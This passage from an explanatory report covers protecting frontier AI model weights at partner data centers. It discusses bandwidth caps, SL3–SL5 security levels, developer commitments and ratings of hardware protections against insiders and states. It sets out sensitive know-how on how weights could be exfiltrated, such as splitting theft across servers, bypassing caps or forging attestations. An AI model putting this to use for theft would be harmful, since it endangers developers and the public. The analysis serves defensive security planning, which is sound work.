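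The ban follows from the task force's main aim, which is to protect an AI company that is close to automating its own research. The task force argues that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from internal research and less from serving customers. *Guy*, a profile of a researcher on the project by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, likewise describes SL5 as a goal for AI companies' "core internal operations". The task force did not try to design a public service that could withstand an OC5 operation, so the ban is weak evidence about whether such a service is possible.

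In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at SL5. The draft allows it inside the isolated network, in "Weight Enclaves" that run only approved code. A partner's building could in principle house one. The weights would arrive on encrypted disks, because the task force forbids direct network links between enclaves. Requests from the company's other offices would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. The partner would supply little more than the building, power and cooling.

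### How a cap on outbound data works

RAND recommends hardware limits on outbound data starting at SL4, and the task force wants them too. Model weights are much larger than the model's answers, so a connection can be fast enough to carry the answers but slow enough that copying the weights would take years. A hacker who controls every computer behind the limit cannot raise it, and the limit slows the theft even if nobody notices it.

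RAND suggests capping a year's output at about 5 percent of the size of the weights, but says the figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, the cap would be 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 12.7 kilobits per second, and at that rate a complete copy would take 20 years.

A thief may not need a complete copy. RAND notes that models often work reasonably well with four bits per weight, and that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous in some designs. It therefore advises owners to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which reduces the cap in this example to five gigabytes a year.

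| What the thief copies from a model with one byte per weight | Cap of 50 GB a year | Cap of 5 GB a year |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 1 TB | 20 years | 200 years |
| All the weights at four bits each, 500 GB | 10 years | 100 years |
| A quarter of the weights at four bits each, 125 GB | 2.5 years | 25 years |

The cap also limits legitimate answers. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the 50-gigabyte cap would support about eight users at a time, and the five-gigabyte cap would not support even one. A service with 1,000 simultaneous users would send out about 6.3 terabytes a year, so a thief who could use that much bandwidth would need 58 days to copy the full terabyte.

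The task force acknowledges that its cap works only if the model is much larger than the output it produces, and that other controls are needed otherwise. It suggests removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, which helps but would not close a gap this large. An owner could instead cap each server separately, but a hacker could then steal the whole model in a year by taking a different twentieth from each of twenty servers with 50-gigabyte caps. RAND's experts argued heatedly over caps. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and interfered with that work.

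The cap limits only what travels through the cables, so it does not stop someone from removing hardware. A terabyte disk fits in a pocket, and the task force relies on encrypted disks for transfers that would exceed its cap. A disk or GPU stolen from a partner site would not hold readable weights, but the thief could still try to extract the GPU's identity key, or leave the site with an interposer that had recorded a decryption key. The operator may also control the equipment that enforces the cap and could run a second cable around it.

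RAND's SL5 limit for isolated networks does count data that leaves on disks and paper. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, and several people must approve each transfer. For a one-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes is 12 times the SL4 allowance, so most of the protection comes from the people who approve the transfers. At a partner's site, those people would have to work for the model's owner.

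### What developers have committed to

AI companies already depend on partner sites. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other companies' closed models through their clouds, and Amazon Bedrock offers Anthropic's Claude. Some sites are overseas. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Helping to operate the site should give OpenAI some control over who touches the servers, but G42, whose chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser, would have close ties to the host state.

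When Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it excluded from their scope sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, and state programs that specifically target the company. A data-center technician working for an intelligence service would probably fall under those exclusions. RAND's SL3 covers insiders without such an exception, so Anthropic's standard for insiders was narrower at the time. Anthropic also said it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth.

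In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticizes two other developers' policies as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 does not cover insiders. OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures even for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Either company may have strengthened its policy since.

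Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. This was her impression, not something the companies had stated. Neither she nor Nevo reports a developer claiming SL4 or SL5 for a partner site. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says that current best practice falls short of SL5. In the March 2026 draft, SL5 is still a goal for 2028 or 2029.

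Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against the most capable states. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could serve government clients and take in any model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The government would also own the full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Government ownership would largely remove the conflict between the owner and the host state for an American company at home, but not for one whose partner site is abroad.

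### Four attackers at three levels

The ratings below are judgments about physical attacks and the forged attestations they make possible. A site that stopped all of these attacks could still miss a level because of its software or staff. The level determines the attacker's resources, so a technician has up to $1 million behind them at SL3 and up to $1 billion at SL5. A thief needs only one way in, so the weakest rating in a column matters most.

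"TEE alone" means Hopper or Blackwell GPUs with an Intel or AMD CPU. "Site controls" means that the model's owner posts its own guards around a locked cage, buys and inspects the servers, and runs a key broker that accepts only those servers. "Tamper response" adds a sealed server that erases its keys and weights during a break-in. The ratings assume that this works as well as in the best HSMs, but nobody has publicly demonstrated tamper response for a large AI server.

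An operator can defeat a TEE that has no other protection, even at SL3, because forging an attestation costs about $500,000 by the earlier estimate. With all three protections, the operator would have to both corrupt the owner's guards and break the seal. Tamper response is less effective against an implant, because a seal fitted around a chip that has already been altered also protects the alteration.

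In the rows for a state, the state governs the site and can overrule the owner's guards. A foreign state would have to recruit a technician or intercept a shipment, and other rows cover those attacks. "Probably" means the protection would probably stop the attack, and "partly" means it would make the attack harder but might well fail to stop it.

| Attacker | Protection | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
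| Technician | TEE alone | Partly | No | No |
| Technician | TEE and site controls | Probably | Partly | No |
| Technician | TEE, site controls and tamper response | Probably | Probably | Partly |
| Operator with a hardware laboratory | TEE alone | No | No | No |
| Operator with a hardware laboratory | TEE and site controls | Probably | Partly | No |
| Operator with a hardware laboratory | TEE, site controls and tamper response | Probably | Probably | Partly |
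| Supply-chain implant | TEE alone | Partly | No | No |
| Supply-chain implant | TEE and site controls | Probably | Partly | No |
| Supply-chain implant | TEE, site controls and tamper response | Probably | Partly | No |
| State that governs the site | TEE alone | Not applicable | No | No |
| State that governs the site | TEE and site controls | Not applicable | No | No |
| State that governs the site | TEE, site controls and tamper response | Not applicable | Partly | No |
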